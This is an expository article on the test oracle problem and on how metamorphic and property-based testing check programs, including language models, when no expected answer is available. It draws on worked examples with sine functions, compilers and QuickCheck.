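# The test oracle problem and metamorphic testing of language models

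## What a test oracle is, and why language models often lack one

A test oracle is any procedure, person or program that decides whether a program's output is acceptable. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle that is both reliable and practical to use. Software engineers have studied this problem since the late 1970s, and it has become more important with language models because much of what people ask them for, such as a summary, advice or a draft letter, has no single correct answer to compare the output with. Metamorphic testing does not need such an answer. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Testers also use general rules that every output must satisfy, checklists of expected behaviour, and second models that grade the first model's output.

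### Where the expected output comes from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains test oracles with a function called isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Suppose a tester runs the function on 1900 and it returns "false". The test has four parts: the input (1900), the program, the output ("false"), and the oracle, which determines whether the output is right. The first three are usually easy to set up. The oracle needs a source for the correct answer, which here is a calendar rule that anyone can apply by hand.

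Conventional testing assumes that a source of expected outcomes exists. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) describes the usual process. The tester chooses an input, determines the expected outcome, runs the program and compares its output with the expected outcome, and any discrepancy counts as a fault. A tester can determine in a few seconds whether a program should report a given year as a leap year, but nobody can determine the expected outcome of a simulation of next century's climate.

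A tester can run the program once and record its output as the expected output. Mughal and Bilal call this an implementation-derived oracle, and they point out that it catches later changes but no bug that is already there. Suppose the programmer forgot the rule about centuries, so that isLeapYear(1900) returns "true", and the tester records "true". The test will pass until somebody fixes the bug, and then it will fail.

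*Nexus* (2025), a paper on generating oracles with several cooperating models, reports a small experiment on which part of a test is hardest to write. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write complete tests from plain-language descriptions in seven sets of programming problems, then sorted the faulty tests by hand. On HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming exercises, 88.89% of the errors were in the expected output and 11.11% were in the input. Bad inputs accounted for no more than 20.29% of the errors on any of the seven sets. Some of this imbalance arises because almost any well-formed value can serve as an input but usually only one can serve as the expected output, which is also why oracles are scarcer than test inputs.

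### Weyuker's non-testable programs

In their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In part of that study, Howden counted how often different testing strategies reveal the errors in a collection of programs, which requires a way to recognise an error.

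Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed that presupposition in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She used the term "oracle assumption" for the belief that a tester can routinely determine whether an output is correct, and argued that this belief is false for many programs. She defined a program as non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Despite the name, people can still run a non-testable program and learn something from the results, but they cannot compare those results with a known answer.

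Weyuker described three classes of such programs. The first consists of programs written to find an answer that isn't already available. The second consists of programs that produce more output than anyone can check. In the third, the tester has misunderstood the specification and so compares the output with the wrong standard. An oracle seems to exist in this case, but the tester rejects correct behaviour and accepts any fault that fits the misunderstanding.

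All three of Weyuker's classes occur with language models. A user asks a model to explain an unfamiliar contract because they don't know what it means. A service that answers millions of prompts a day produces far more text than its developers can read. And a grader who takes "concise" to mean "under fifty words", when the developer meant "without padding", has misunderstood the requirement, as the tester does in Weyuker's last class.

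Her remedy for the lack of a full oracle was a partial oracle, a way to recognise some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. Her example was an accounting program that reported a company's assets as $300. The tester did not need to know the correct figure to reject this one, because no plausible figure was anywhere near $300. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by an instructor of testing courses, gives a similar example: few people can multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their heads, but anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000. However, the same tester would have accepted an asset total that was wrong by a tenth. A partial oracle of this kind can therefore reveal a fault by rejecting an output, but the tester learns little from an output it accepts.

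### Four categories of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from the years 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What the verdict rests on | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal description of the intended behaviour | Adding an item to a stack that has room and then removing it must leave the stack as it was | 317 |
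| Derived | Other material, such as documentation, an earlier version or further runs of the program | The new version must give the same answers as the old one | 245 |
| Implicit | General knowledge of what is nearly always wrong | The program must not crash | 76 |
| No automatable oracle | A person's judgement | A tester reads the output and decides | 56 |

The counts measure researchers' interest, which differs from what testers do in practice. Barr and colleagues note that most testers in industry have no formal specification to work from, and that existing specifications quickly fall out of date. Testers then turn to derived oracles. These include pseudo-oracles, which are separately written programs for the same task, and metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs for related inputs must be related. Implicit oracles need no knowledge of what the program is for, so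 they take little effort and apply to nearly every program. Context still matters, because a crash, normally a failure, is the desired result for a tool built to find crashes.

When all of these fail, a person has to check the output. Research in the last category tries to reduce this effort, for example by shortening tests or making their inputs easier to read. In one line of work that the survey describes, an early statistical language model scored generated test strings by how much they resembled real words. People judged the resulting tests faster and more accurately than tests built from random characters.

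For language models, the type of oracle available depends on the property being tested. A developer can specify that a reply must be valid JSON, a strict format for exchanging data, and check this automatically. An empty reply, or one that repeats the same phrase for a page, fails an implicit oracle. But neither check shows whether the reply is true or useful. To judge that, the developer usually has to pay people to read the replies, which is the method in the bottom row of the table.

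Mughal and Bilal add a source of verdicts that was not relevant when the 2015 survey was written: what a language model has absorbed in training. When somebody asks a model whether an output is correct without supplying a specification, reference or criteria, the verdict rests on that training alone. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reached a verdict without any specification. They also insist that "LLM as a judge", the usual name for having a model do the grading, describes only how a verdict is computed. The same judge may be applying a written specification, a rubric (a list of grading criteria) that a person supplied, or only its own training, and these deserve different amounts of trust. Mughal and Bilal concede that their ranking of sources is conceptual and that they did not measure error rates. They also left out studies in which the language model is itself the program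 under test, so their proportions do not apply to that case, but the question they propose asking first, what one would point to in defending the verdict, still applies.

### Misses and false alarms

An oracle can be wrong in two ways, and Barr and colleagues define both with a little logic. Let *a* stand for a test, meaning an input together with the output that the tester observed. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts the test, and G(a) that the behaviour really is correct. G is the ground truth. Barr and colleagues treat it as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they note that outside trivial cases nobody has access to it. They then call an oracle

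- sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts is correct;
- complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts whatever is correct.

A failure of soundness is a miss, in which the oracle accepts faulty behaviour, and a failure of completeness is a false alarm, in which it rejects acceptable behaviour. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* borrows "miss" and "false alarm" from decision theory, and they are plainer and easier to keep apart than "soundness" and "completeness".

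*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives everyday examples of false alarms and misses. If the expected value is 1⅓ and the program prints 1.3334, which is accurate enough for the application, a strict comparison raises a false alarm. If the oracle inspects only some of the program's outputs, it misses faults that appear only in the others. In the teaching essay's example of a miss, a program takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and returns 4, and an oracle that compares only the number passes the program.

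An oracle that accepts every output never raises a false alarm, but it misses every fault. Staats and colleagues used this case against an older formal definition of testing, which such an oracle would satisfy. Rejecting every output catches every fault but raises a false alarm whenever the output is correct. A report that a method produced no false alarms therefore means little unless we also know how many faults it missed.

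Barr and colleagues extend the definitions to oracles whose verdicts vary from one consultation to the next, as those of a human grader or a language model may. Such an oracle D̃ is probabilistically sound if

P(D̃(a) = 1) > ½ + ε ⇒ G(a),

where ε is a margin large enough to matter. Whenever the oracle is clearly more likely than a coin toss to accept a test, in other words, the behaviour must be correct. The margin allows a tester to consult the oracle many times on the same test, take the majority, and reach any desired level of confidence. But repetition removes only the variation. If a grader wrongly accepts a particular answer in 80 consultations out of 100, the definition fails for that answer, and a majority vote will make the wrong verdict more stable.

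### What makes language models hard to judge

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists four properties of language models that make it hard to use an ordinary oracle: their output is open-ended, many inputs have several valid responses, behaviour depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs. Terragni also gives an economic reason. Developers used to assemble thousands of labelled examples to train a system for one task, and could set some aside for testing. Developers who use a ready-made language model skip that work, so they have no labelled examples to test with. Failures can also be rare and sensitive to small changes of wording, so developers may need to test millions of inputs to be confident in a system, more than anyone can afford to have labelled.

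When a prompt has several valid responses, it is hard to write an oracle that compares the output with an expected answer. Thousands of different letters could politely decline an invitation, and an oracle that requires a match with one stored letter would raise a false alarm on nearly all of them. Requiring only similar words would reduce the false alarms but miss real errors, because "the meeting is on Tuesday" and "the meeting is not on Tuesday" differ by one word.

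Agents are systems that let a language model take actions with software tools over many steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes their correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the tester has to recognise a range of acceptable behaviour instead of checking for one expected value. The range also depends on the user. A reply that suits a technical lead may be useless to a product manager who typed the same words, and an oracle given only the prompt and the reply cannot identify which of them asked.

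Many requirements are also vague. Developers want a model to be helpful, harmless or polite, but none of these goals comes with a procedure for checking it. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) recommend breaking each goal into specific properties. For example, "safe" might become "contains no offensive language" and "does not encourage harmful behaviour". This helps, but checking the properties still requires judgement, and a reply can satisfy all of them and still fail the goal. If a helpful answer must address the question, stay on topic and include an example, a confident but wrong explanation could meet all three requirements.

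A single verdict is hard to interpret when a model's output varies between runs. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but Dobslaw and colleagues cite evidence that repeated queries can produce inconsistent outputs even then. They therefore distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges one run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on many runs of the same input. How the verdicts should be combined depends on the requirement. For "the response must be valid JSON" they would fail the system on a single violation, while for "the response should be polite" they would accept a majority of polite runs. The stricter rule can require many runs to detect a rare fault. If a model breaks the format in one reply out of fifty, ten runs will all be valid about 82% of the time (0.98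 to the tenth power), and the oracle will miss the fault.

People traditionally judge the output when no other oracle is available, but Terragni warns that human labellers may not agree on what "correct" looks like. He gives no figures, and the extent of disagreement surely depends on the task. A third grader will probably help if two graders disagree because one overlooked an error. But if they disagree because one values brevity and the other thoroughness, a third grader only decides which preference wins, and it is doubtful that any ground truth exists.

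### Tasks and the oracles they allow

These difficulties affect some language model tasks more than others. Arithmetic has an almost perfect oracle because a calculator gives the correct answer. The tester only has to find the model's answer in its text and allow for harmless differences in format.

Code is much easier to check than prose because, as Terragni observes, it either compiles or does not, and it passes its tests or fails them. Still, a set of tests is a partial oracle, since it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and its expected outputs can be wrong. If a model wrote the tests, the *Nexus* experiment suggests that the expected outputs are the first place to look for mistakes.

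A checker can compare a summary with its source document and look for claims that the document does not support. Two careful people will often agree about which claims those are. It is harder to judge whether the summary left out something important, because that depends on what the reader wanted the summary for.

There is usually nothing to compare advice against. Its consequences arrive late, and the adviser may never hear of them. Even a full account of them would not show what would have happened had the person done something else, and good advice can still lead to a bad outcome. Graders instead judge whether the advice sounds sensible, which rewards fluent writing as well as good judgement.

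Forecasts have a reliable oracle, the actual outcome, but it isn't available when the forecast is made. An election forecast can't be checked until the election is over. Even then, a single result is weak evidence about the quality of a probability estimate, since a forecaster who gave the loser a 70% chance may have been right to do so. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many resolved questions, and for questions about the distant future, too few may resolve in time to be useful.

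### Circularity

Testers with a poorer oracle are more tempted to ask another language model, or the same one, for a verdict. This risks circularity, where the verdict depends on the same source of error as the output being judged. If a model learned a false date from its training text, writes that date in an answer and then grades the answer, a pass is no evidence that the date is right. Circularity comes in degrees and is older than language models. For example, the tester who recorded the faulty output of isLeapYear as the expected value had built a completely circular test.

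Evaluation researchers use the word in related senses. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), it means a feedback loop in which an evaluation's assumptions and the design of the system being evaluated reinforce each other until the scores no longer reflect what people prefer. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading machine-written reports, addresses the narrower case in which one model both writes a text and scores it. It warns that this can happen unintentionally when two parts of a system share an underlying model or a similar prompt.

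## How metamorphic testing replaces the expected answer with a relation

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to either of two questions may still know how the answers should compare. Suppose a route planner gives 3,300 km as the shortest drive from Lisbon to Warsaw and 3,450 km as the shortest drive back. If every road on its map runs both ways, the two distances should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true distance.

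Metamorphic testing turns this reasoning into a method. The tester chooses a source input (Lisbon to Warsaw), transforms it into a follow-up input (Warsaw to Lisbon), runs the program on both, and checks the outputs against a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the outputs should be related when the inputs are related in a particular way. If the inputs are related as the rule requires but the outputs are not, the tester has found a violation.

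### The original proposal

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their aim was slightly different: to make use of tests that reveal no error. Testers usually set these tests aside, which Chen and colleagues thought wasted information. They proposed that the tester assume the program is still faulty, ask which errors the passed test could have missed, and use its input and output to build a new test that looks for them.

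Their first example is a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. The faulty version skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. When the tester searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly returns position 6. The tester then knows that 18 must be at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but searching for either one returns "not found".

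That program has an easy oracle, since anyone can look at the sixth entry. The shortest path through a large network is harder to check. A tester can confirm that the returned path consists of real links, but not that every other path is longer. Chen and colleagues suggested swapping the start and the destination, as in the route-planner example. They also suggested picking a point on the returned path, asking for the shortest distance from the start to that point and from that point to the destination, and checking that these two distances add up to the original one.

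Their last example is solving systems of linear equations, where a tester can check a solution directly by substituting it into the equations. A faulty program passed this check on a system of three equations. When the tester listed the same equations in a different order, which cannot change the solution, the program no longer found it. The reordered input exposed a fault that a perfect check of the first output would have missed, so metamorphic testing can be useful even to a tester who has an oracle.

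Before the 1998 report, researchers had checked numerical programs against mathematical identities, as Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*. The report extended this approach from identities to relations of any kind.

### The definition

Let f be the function that a program should compute. In the most common form, which Terragni abbreviates to R_i ⇒ R_o, a metamorphic relation states that

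R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

R_i is a relation among the inputs, and R_o is a relation among the outputs. For the route planner, R_i holds when x₂ is x₁ with the two cities swapped, and R_o holds when the two distances are equal. The tester replaces f with the actual program and checks whether R_o still holds.

This form doesn't cover the relation about a point on the shortest path. The tester learns which points are on the path only after running the program, so the follow-up inputs depend on both the first input and its output. The review *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives a more general definition. If X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs, a metamorphic relation is a set R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ containing the combinations of n inputs and n outputs that a correct program could produce. Some of the inputs are source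 inputs, and the tester constructs the others from them and, if necessary, from their outputs.

In both forms, the relation must follow logically from what f is, which makes it a necessary property of f, and it must involve more than one input. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is a necessary property but concerns a single input, so Chen and colleagues do not count it as a metamorphic relation. They also exclude comparisons between two programs on the same input, the pseudo-oracle approach described in the previous section.

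A metamorphic relation doesn't have to require equal outputs. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should not increase the number of results. Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so the relation held. Any second figure from zero to 4.2 million would have satisfied it, so a relation this loose can miss large errors. Many relations also hold only under certain conditions. Swapping the start and destination should not change the length of a route if every road is two-way, but one-way streets can make the return journey longer.

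### A program that returns twice the sine

Suppose a program should compute sin x, with x in radians, but a bug makes it return 2 sin x. A tester with no table of sines runs the program on 0.5 and gets 0.9589, twice the correct value of 0.4794. The result looks plausible because it lies between −1 and 1. The tester then tries four relations.

| Relation | Follow-up input | Program's output | Result |
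|---|---|---|---|
| sin(π − x) = sin x | 2.6416 | 0.9589 | Holds |
| sin(−x) = −sin x | −0.5 | −0.9589 | Holds |
| sin(x + 2π) = sin x | 6.7832 | 0.9589 | Holds |
| sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | 1.0708 | 1.7552 | Violated: the squares add up to 4 |

The faulty program satisfies the first three relations at every input, because the factor of two appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. These relations are mildly circular. Each compares two outputs of the same program, so it misses any error that affects both in the same way. The fourth relation detects the error because it compares the program's outputs with the number 1, which comes from geometry. The faulty program gives 4 sin²x + 4 cos²x, which is 4 for every x.

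The tester could also have noticed here that 1.7552 is too large to be a sine. A program that returned half the sine would always give outputs within the permitted range, but it would still violate the fourth relation, with a total of ¼.

A violation proves that the program is faulty, provided that the relation is necessary and the tester has allowed for rounding. If both outputs were correct, the relation would hold, so at least one must be wrong, but the violation does not show which. Here both are wrong. A different program might approximate the sine by the first three terms of a series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. This approximation is accurate to five decimal places at 0.5, but at π − 0.5 it gives 0.6413 instead of 0.4794. The first relation fails, although only the follow-up output is wrong. A tester who sees only the two numbers needs other evidence, such as a hand calculation, to know that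 the first output is correct.

A pass proves much less, because the two outputs may be correct or may be wrong in a way that fits the relation. A program that ignores its input and always returns the same number passes every relation that requires equal outputs, including the first and third in the table. It also passes the second if that number is 0, or the fourth if it is 1/√2, because ½ + ½ = 1.

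No constant passes all four, but a program that returns −sin x does. It passes them at every input, so no amount of testing with these relations would find the fault. Checking a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, would expose it. Chen and colleagues write in their 2018 review that metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that even a complete set of them might not amount to an oracle. A set of valid relations is therefore a partial oracle that raises no false alarms but can miss faults.

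### Finding and choosing relations

Testers usually find relations by thinking about what the program should do, without a set procedure. The relations they find depend partly on the description they start from, as Chen and colleagues show with the sine function. If the specification is the infinite series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, it is easy to see that sin(−x) = −sin x, because every power is odd. Deriving sin(π − x) = sin x from the same series takes difficult algebra, but the relation is much easier to see from a geometric definition.

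The choice of relation can affect which faults the tester finds. The program that stopped after three terms satisfies sin(−x) = −sin x exactly, because its three terms are all odd powers, but it violates sin(π − x) = sin x. A relation that follows directly from the programmer's formula may still hold when the programmer has misapplied that formula, so it is worth looking for relations in a different description of the task.

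In a more systematic method called METRIC, the tester lists the inputs and conditions that affect the program, divides each into separate cases, and uses these to look for relations. Chen and colleagues consider it widely applicable, but concede that it still depends on the tester's expertise. Other researchers have inferred relations from repeated runs of the program under test, but a faulty program can produce faulty relations. Applied to the program that returns 2 sin x, this method would infer that the two squares add up to 4, and the program would then pass. The test would be as circular as the one built from the recorded output of isLeapYear. Chen and colleagues still see some use in such relations as hints that a person can compare with the specification.

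More recently, researchers have asked language models to propose relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies and describes models that suggest relations after reading requirements, documentation or source code. Requirements state what the program should do, while source code records what it does, including its faults. A model that works only from the code may therefore repeat the mistake of inferring relations from the program's runs.

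Testers then have to decide which candidate relations are worth running. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) summarises earlier work suggesting that testers choose relations that make the program behave very differently on the source and follow-up inputs. If both inputs take the same path through the code, they will probably trigger the same fault, and its effects on the two outputs may cancel out.

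The same reasoning favours a varied set of relations. The first three sine relations are all symmetries, and they all miss any error that multiplies the result by a constant. A fourth symmetry would probably add little. The relation about squares is more valuable because it can detect this kind of error.

Source inputs also matter, although researchers have studied them less. According to figures quoted in the 2018 review, 57% of source inputs in earlier studies were random and 34% came from existing sets of tests.

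### How close a few relations come to an oracle

Liu and colleagues measured how well metamorphic relations can substitute for an oracle. They chose five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into knapsacks. They then used a tool to make thousands of faulty versions, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign.

The relations came from computer science and software engineering students who had never used metamorphic testing. After three hours of training, each student worked alone for ninety minutes per program and wrote down as many relations as possible. The trainers discarded the invalid ones and kept 99.

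The researchers compared these relations with two alternatives, allowing each method up to 1,000 test inputs per program. In the first, the tester has no oracle and notices a fault only when the program crashes. In the second, the tester has an oracle, for which the researchers used the original program, whose correct outputs they could compare with those of the faulty versions. If crashes alone reveal C faulty versions, the oracle reveals O and the relations reveal M, the score is

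(M − C) / (O − C).

A score of 0 means the relations detected no more faulty versions than crashes alone revealed, and a score of 1 means they detected as many as the oracle did.

| Program | Faulty versions | Valid relations | Average number needed to score 0.9 | Score with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindKNN | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| MinimizeDFA | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| MultipleKnapsack | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
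| SparseMatrixMultiply | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| SetCover | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Three to six relations, picked arbitrarily from a program's list, were enough on average to close 90% of the gap in fault detection between crashes and an oracle. Some scores exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs, which the oracle did not check, triggered additional faults.

Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own, but 14 scored below 0.1, so a tester who writes only one could easily end up with a weak one. The list of relations that one student wrote for one program was more dependable, scoring at least 0.9 in 30 of 51 cases.

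Liu and colleagues also tested whether using a variety of relations helps. Four people with experience of the method sorted the relations into groups that seemed similar to them. The researchers then compared sets with at most one relation from each group against random sets of the same size. Over all programs and sorters, the varied sets found more faulty versions, and their results were more consistent. For two of the five programs, however, the average number of faulty versions found did not differ significantly when the researchers combined the four sorters' groupings. The sorters also disagreed about which relations were similar, dividing the 16 relations for one program into anywhere from 4 to 13 groups.

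The students' relations also detected three real faults in the original programs, two in MultipleKnapsack and one in SparseMatrixMultiply, before the researchers introduced any faults of their own. SparseMatrixMultiply set the wrong element of an array to 1, and 17 of its 22 relations detected the error.

Liu and colleagues use an analogy with polynomials to explain why so few relations work so well. Suppose a program should compute one polynomial but a bug makes it compute another, and neither has degree higher than n. The two can agree at no more than n inputs, so a few inputs chosen at random will almost certainly reveal the difference. Each relation is compared to one of these inputs. The analogy is helpful for faults that show up almost everywhere, but relations can all miss the same fault in a way that randomly chosen inputs do not. For example, the program that returned −sin x satisfied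 four different relations at every input.

Some conditions of the experiment also favoured the method. The programs were small and had clear specifications, and each faulty version contained a single artificial fault. All 99 relations held on the corrected originals before the main comparison began, so false alarms were impossible. The scores therefore measure how many faults correct relations catch, not how often a tester would write an incorrect one.

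### Compilers, old benchmarks and a simulated social network

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can execute. These instructions are usually far too long to check by hand, and an error in them can make a correct program give wrong answers. In *Compiler validation via equivalence modulo inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) tested two widely used C compilers, GCC and LLVM, with a relation that requires no knowledge of how compilers work.

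Le and colleagues ran a program on one input, recorded which parts of the code ran, and randomly deleted some of the parts that didn't. Suppose the program contains a block that runs only if a number exceeds 100, and the input is 5. Deleting the block cannot affect the result for 5, so the original and the shortened program must give the same output once compiled. They may differ on other inputs, but the test never uses those. The compiler, however, has to produce instructions that work for every input, so the deletion can change how it rearranges the remaining code. If the two outputs for 5 then differ, the compiler has compiled at least one of the programs incorrectly.

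Le and colleagues report that they used this relation to find 147 developer-confirmed bugs in eleven months. In 95 of them, the compiler had produced incorrect code, which a tester looking only for compiler crashes would have missed. The relation requires that the rules of the language determine the program's result. If a C program reads a variable that it never set, the rules do not determine the result, and two different outputs may both be permissible.

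An earlier team had also applied metamorphic testing to compilers and found one fault in GCC and one in another compiler. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of relation, though the two teams may also have run different numbers of tests. Later work supports the view that the choice of transformation matters. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le and Sun, 2015) reported 72 new bugs in GCC and LLVM over 19 months, found with a tool that searched for more elaborate changes to the source program. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, 2016) described a tool that also changed code the program does execute, and it found 168 confirmed bugs in 13 months. These totals show that the method finds real faults in heavily used software, but the proportion it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the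 compilers contained.

According to the 2018 review, metamorphic testing also found previously unknown faults in three of the seven small programs in the Siemens suite, which researchers had used for two decades to compare testing techniques. Because these programs had already been through many kinds of test, the discoveries probably owe as much to the unusual follow-up inputs as to the relations used to check the outputs.

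Meta, which owns Facebook, has used metamorphic testing on a simulation called WW. A talk at the DeepTest workshop (2021) described WW as a simulation on the company's real infrastructure, in which bots imitate users so that engineers can detect and prevent harmful behaviour on the platform. Nobody can predict exactly what the bots will do, so it is hard to specify an expected outcome. A tester can still state a relation, for example that a stricter limit on messages should not increase how many the bots send.

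*Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and Berezin, 2021) describes testing a simulation at Meta, in what it presents as the first reported use of metamorphic testing in an industrial continuous integration system, which tests code changes automatically as engineers submit them. About half of the tests were flaky when the simulation ran online, meaning the same test could pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. None were flaky when it ran offline. Flakiness matters in metamorphic testing because two outputs can differ by chance alone, and a violation that disappears on the next run is poor evidence of a fault. However, the improvement came from running the simulation offline, and the figures do not show how many faults the relations found.

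### When the relation is wrong

A metamorphic relation comes from someone's understanding of the task, which can be mistaken. Suppose the sine program is correct and takes radians, but the tester believes it takes degrees and writes the first relation as sin(180 − x) = sin x. The program returns 0.4794 for 0.5 and −0.4162 for 179.5, which violates the relation. This false alarm is fairly harmless because the tester will investigate and probably notice the mistake.

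The outcome is worse if the programmer has made the same mistake as the tester, and both have read a specification that asks for radians as asking for degrees. The program then correctly computes the sine of an angle in degrees, and it satisfies all four relations because the tester has written them in degrees too. Every test passes, but users who enter radians get wrong answers. Weyuker's third class of non-testable programs contains such cases. Although the tester never copied an answer from the program, the verdict is circular because the fault and the relations come from the same misreading.

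Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in a specification would weaken metamorphic testing, and they checked their specifications carefully before giving them to the students. Even so, 11 of the 110 distinct relations that the students proposed were invalid. The trainers could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute by reading it, but they knew the specifications very well. A developer who is the only person to have read the requirements has nobody else who can check the relations this way.

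A shared misreading is less likely if a second person writes the relations from the original requirements without seeing the code. Having a language model write them gives less protection if the same model also wrote the program, because it may misread an ambiguous requirement the same way both times. Relations on text carry a further risk, because a tester who expects the same answer to a paraphrased question has to be sure that the paraphrase kept the meaning.

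## Property-based testing: general rules checked on generated inputs

Testers can often state a rule that every correct output must satisfy, even when they don't know what any particular output should be. For example, a sorting program must return its items in order whatever list it receives. In property-based testing, the tester writes such a rule, called a property, and a tool generates many inputs and checks whether the property holds for each one.

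Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the claim under test as

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means the program is supposed to handle input x, f is the program, and P is the property. X usually contains far too many inputs to try them all, so the tool tries a sample.

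### From a property to a small counterexample

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool of the same name for the programming language Haskell. One of its examples tests a function that reverses a list. The tester first writes the property that reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list separately and joining them in the opposite order. The tester then chooses a generator, which is code that produces random inputs, in this case lists of whole numbers. QuickCheck checks the property on 100 inputs by default and reports either that they all passed or an input that failed.

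Claessen and Hughes also tried a mistaken version of this property, which left out the change of order. QuickCheck refuted it on the first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. The function was correct, so this was a false alarm. When they tested their own program for matching symbolic expressions, they also found errors in the properties they had written but none in the matching code.

A randomly generated input that fails may be large, which makes the fault hard to see. Suppose a function fails on any list that contains a negative number, and the tool finds a failing list of forty numbers. The tool can then shrink the list by removing items and simplifying numbers, keeping each smaller list that still fails, until it reaches [−1]. The original QuickCheck did not include shrinking, but an early user, Andy Gill, added a version of it.

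*Hypothesis* (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019) describes a later library for Python that shrinks failing inputs automatically. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson) explains that Hypothesis simplifies the sequence of random choices that produced the failing input and runs the generator again, rather than editing the input directly. A generator that makes only sorted lists will therefore still make sorted lists during shrinking, so the tester won't end up with a small input that the program was never meant to handle. Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and replays them in later runs.

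The generator largely determines what a test can find. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list, with the property that the result must also be sorted. They first generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. The property passed 100 tests, but 49 of the lists were empty and 32 contained a single item. Lists that short are always sorted, while longer random lists usually aren't, so the filter had removed most of the useful cases. They recommend writing a generator that produces sorted lists directly.

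### Properties of one run and of several

A tester can check some properties on a single run, such as whether the output is sorted or has a valid format. A property like this may be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that loses some of its items but passes because the rest are in order. The tester also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input, which is easy to get slightly wrong. The opening example in the Hypothesis documentation compares the set of values before and after sorting. A set ignores repeats, so a program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would pass.

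A property can also be stricter than the specification. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of ties in sorting. If a program sorts employees by department and the specification doesn't require people within each department to stay in their original order, a test that expects that order will reject correct programs.

Other properties involve several runs. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, report a bug that violated a similar rule. A function in a software kit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a table into chunks that would recombine into the original, but it returned the first chunk repeatedly. Round-trip checks can still miss faults that cancel out. A compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged would pass.

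Properties that involve several runs of a program overlap with metamorphic relations. For example, reversing a list twice should restore it, which is a metamorphic relation whose follow-up input is the first output. Compressing data and then decompressing it should also restore the original, but this involves two functions, so it fits the definition only if the tester counts them as one program with two modes. The two methods combine easily because a property-based testing tool can generate the source inputs for a metamorphic relation. When Naziri and colleagues had language models write property-based tests for ten large programs, 41% of the oracles compared an output with that of another run or another implementation.

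### What a series of passes shows

Let p be the probability that a generated input violates the property. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. QuickCheck's default of 100 passing tests gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and 3,000 passing tests lower that bound to about 0.1%.

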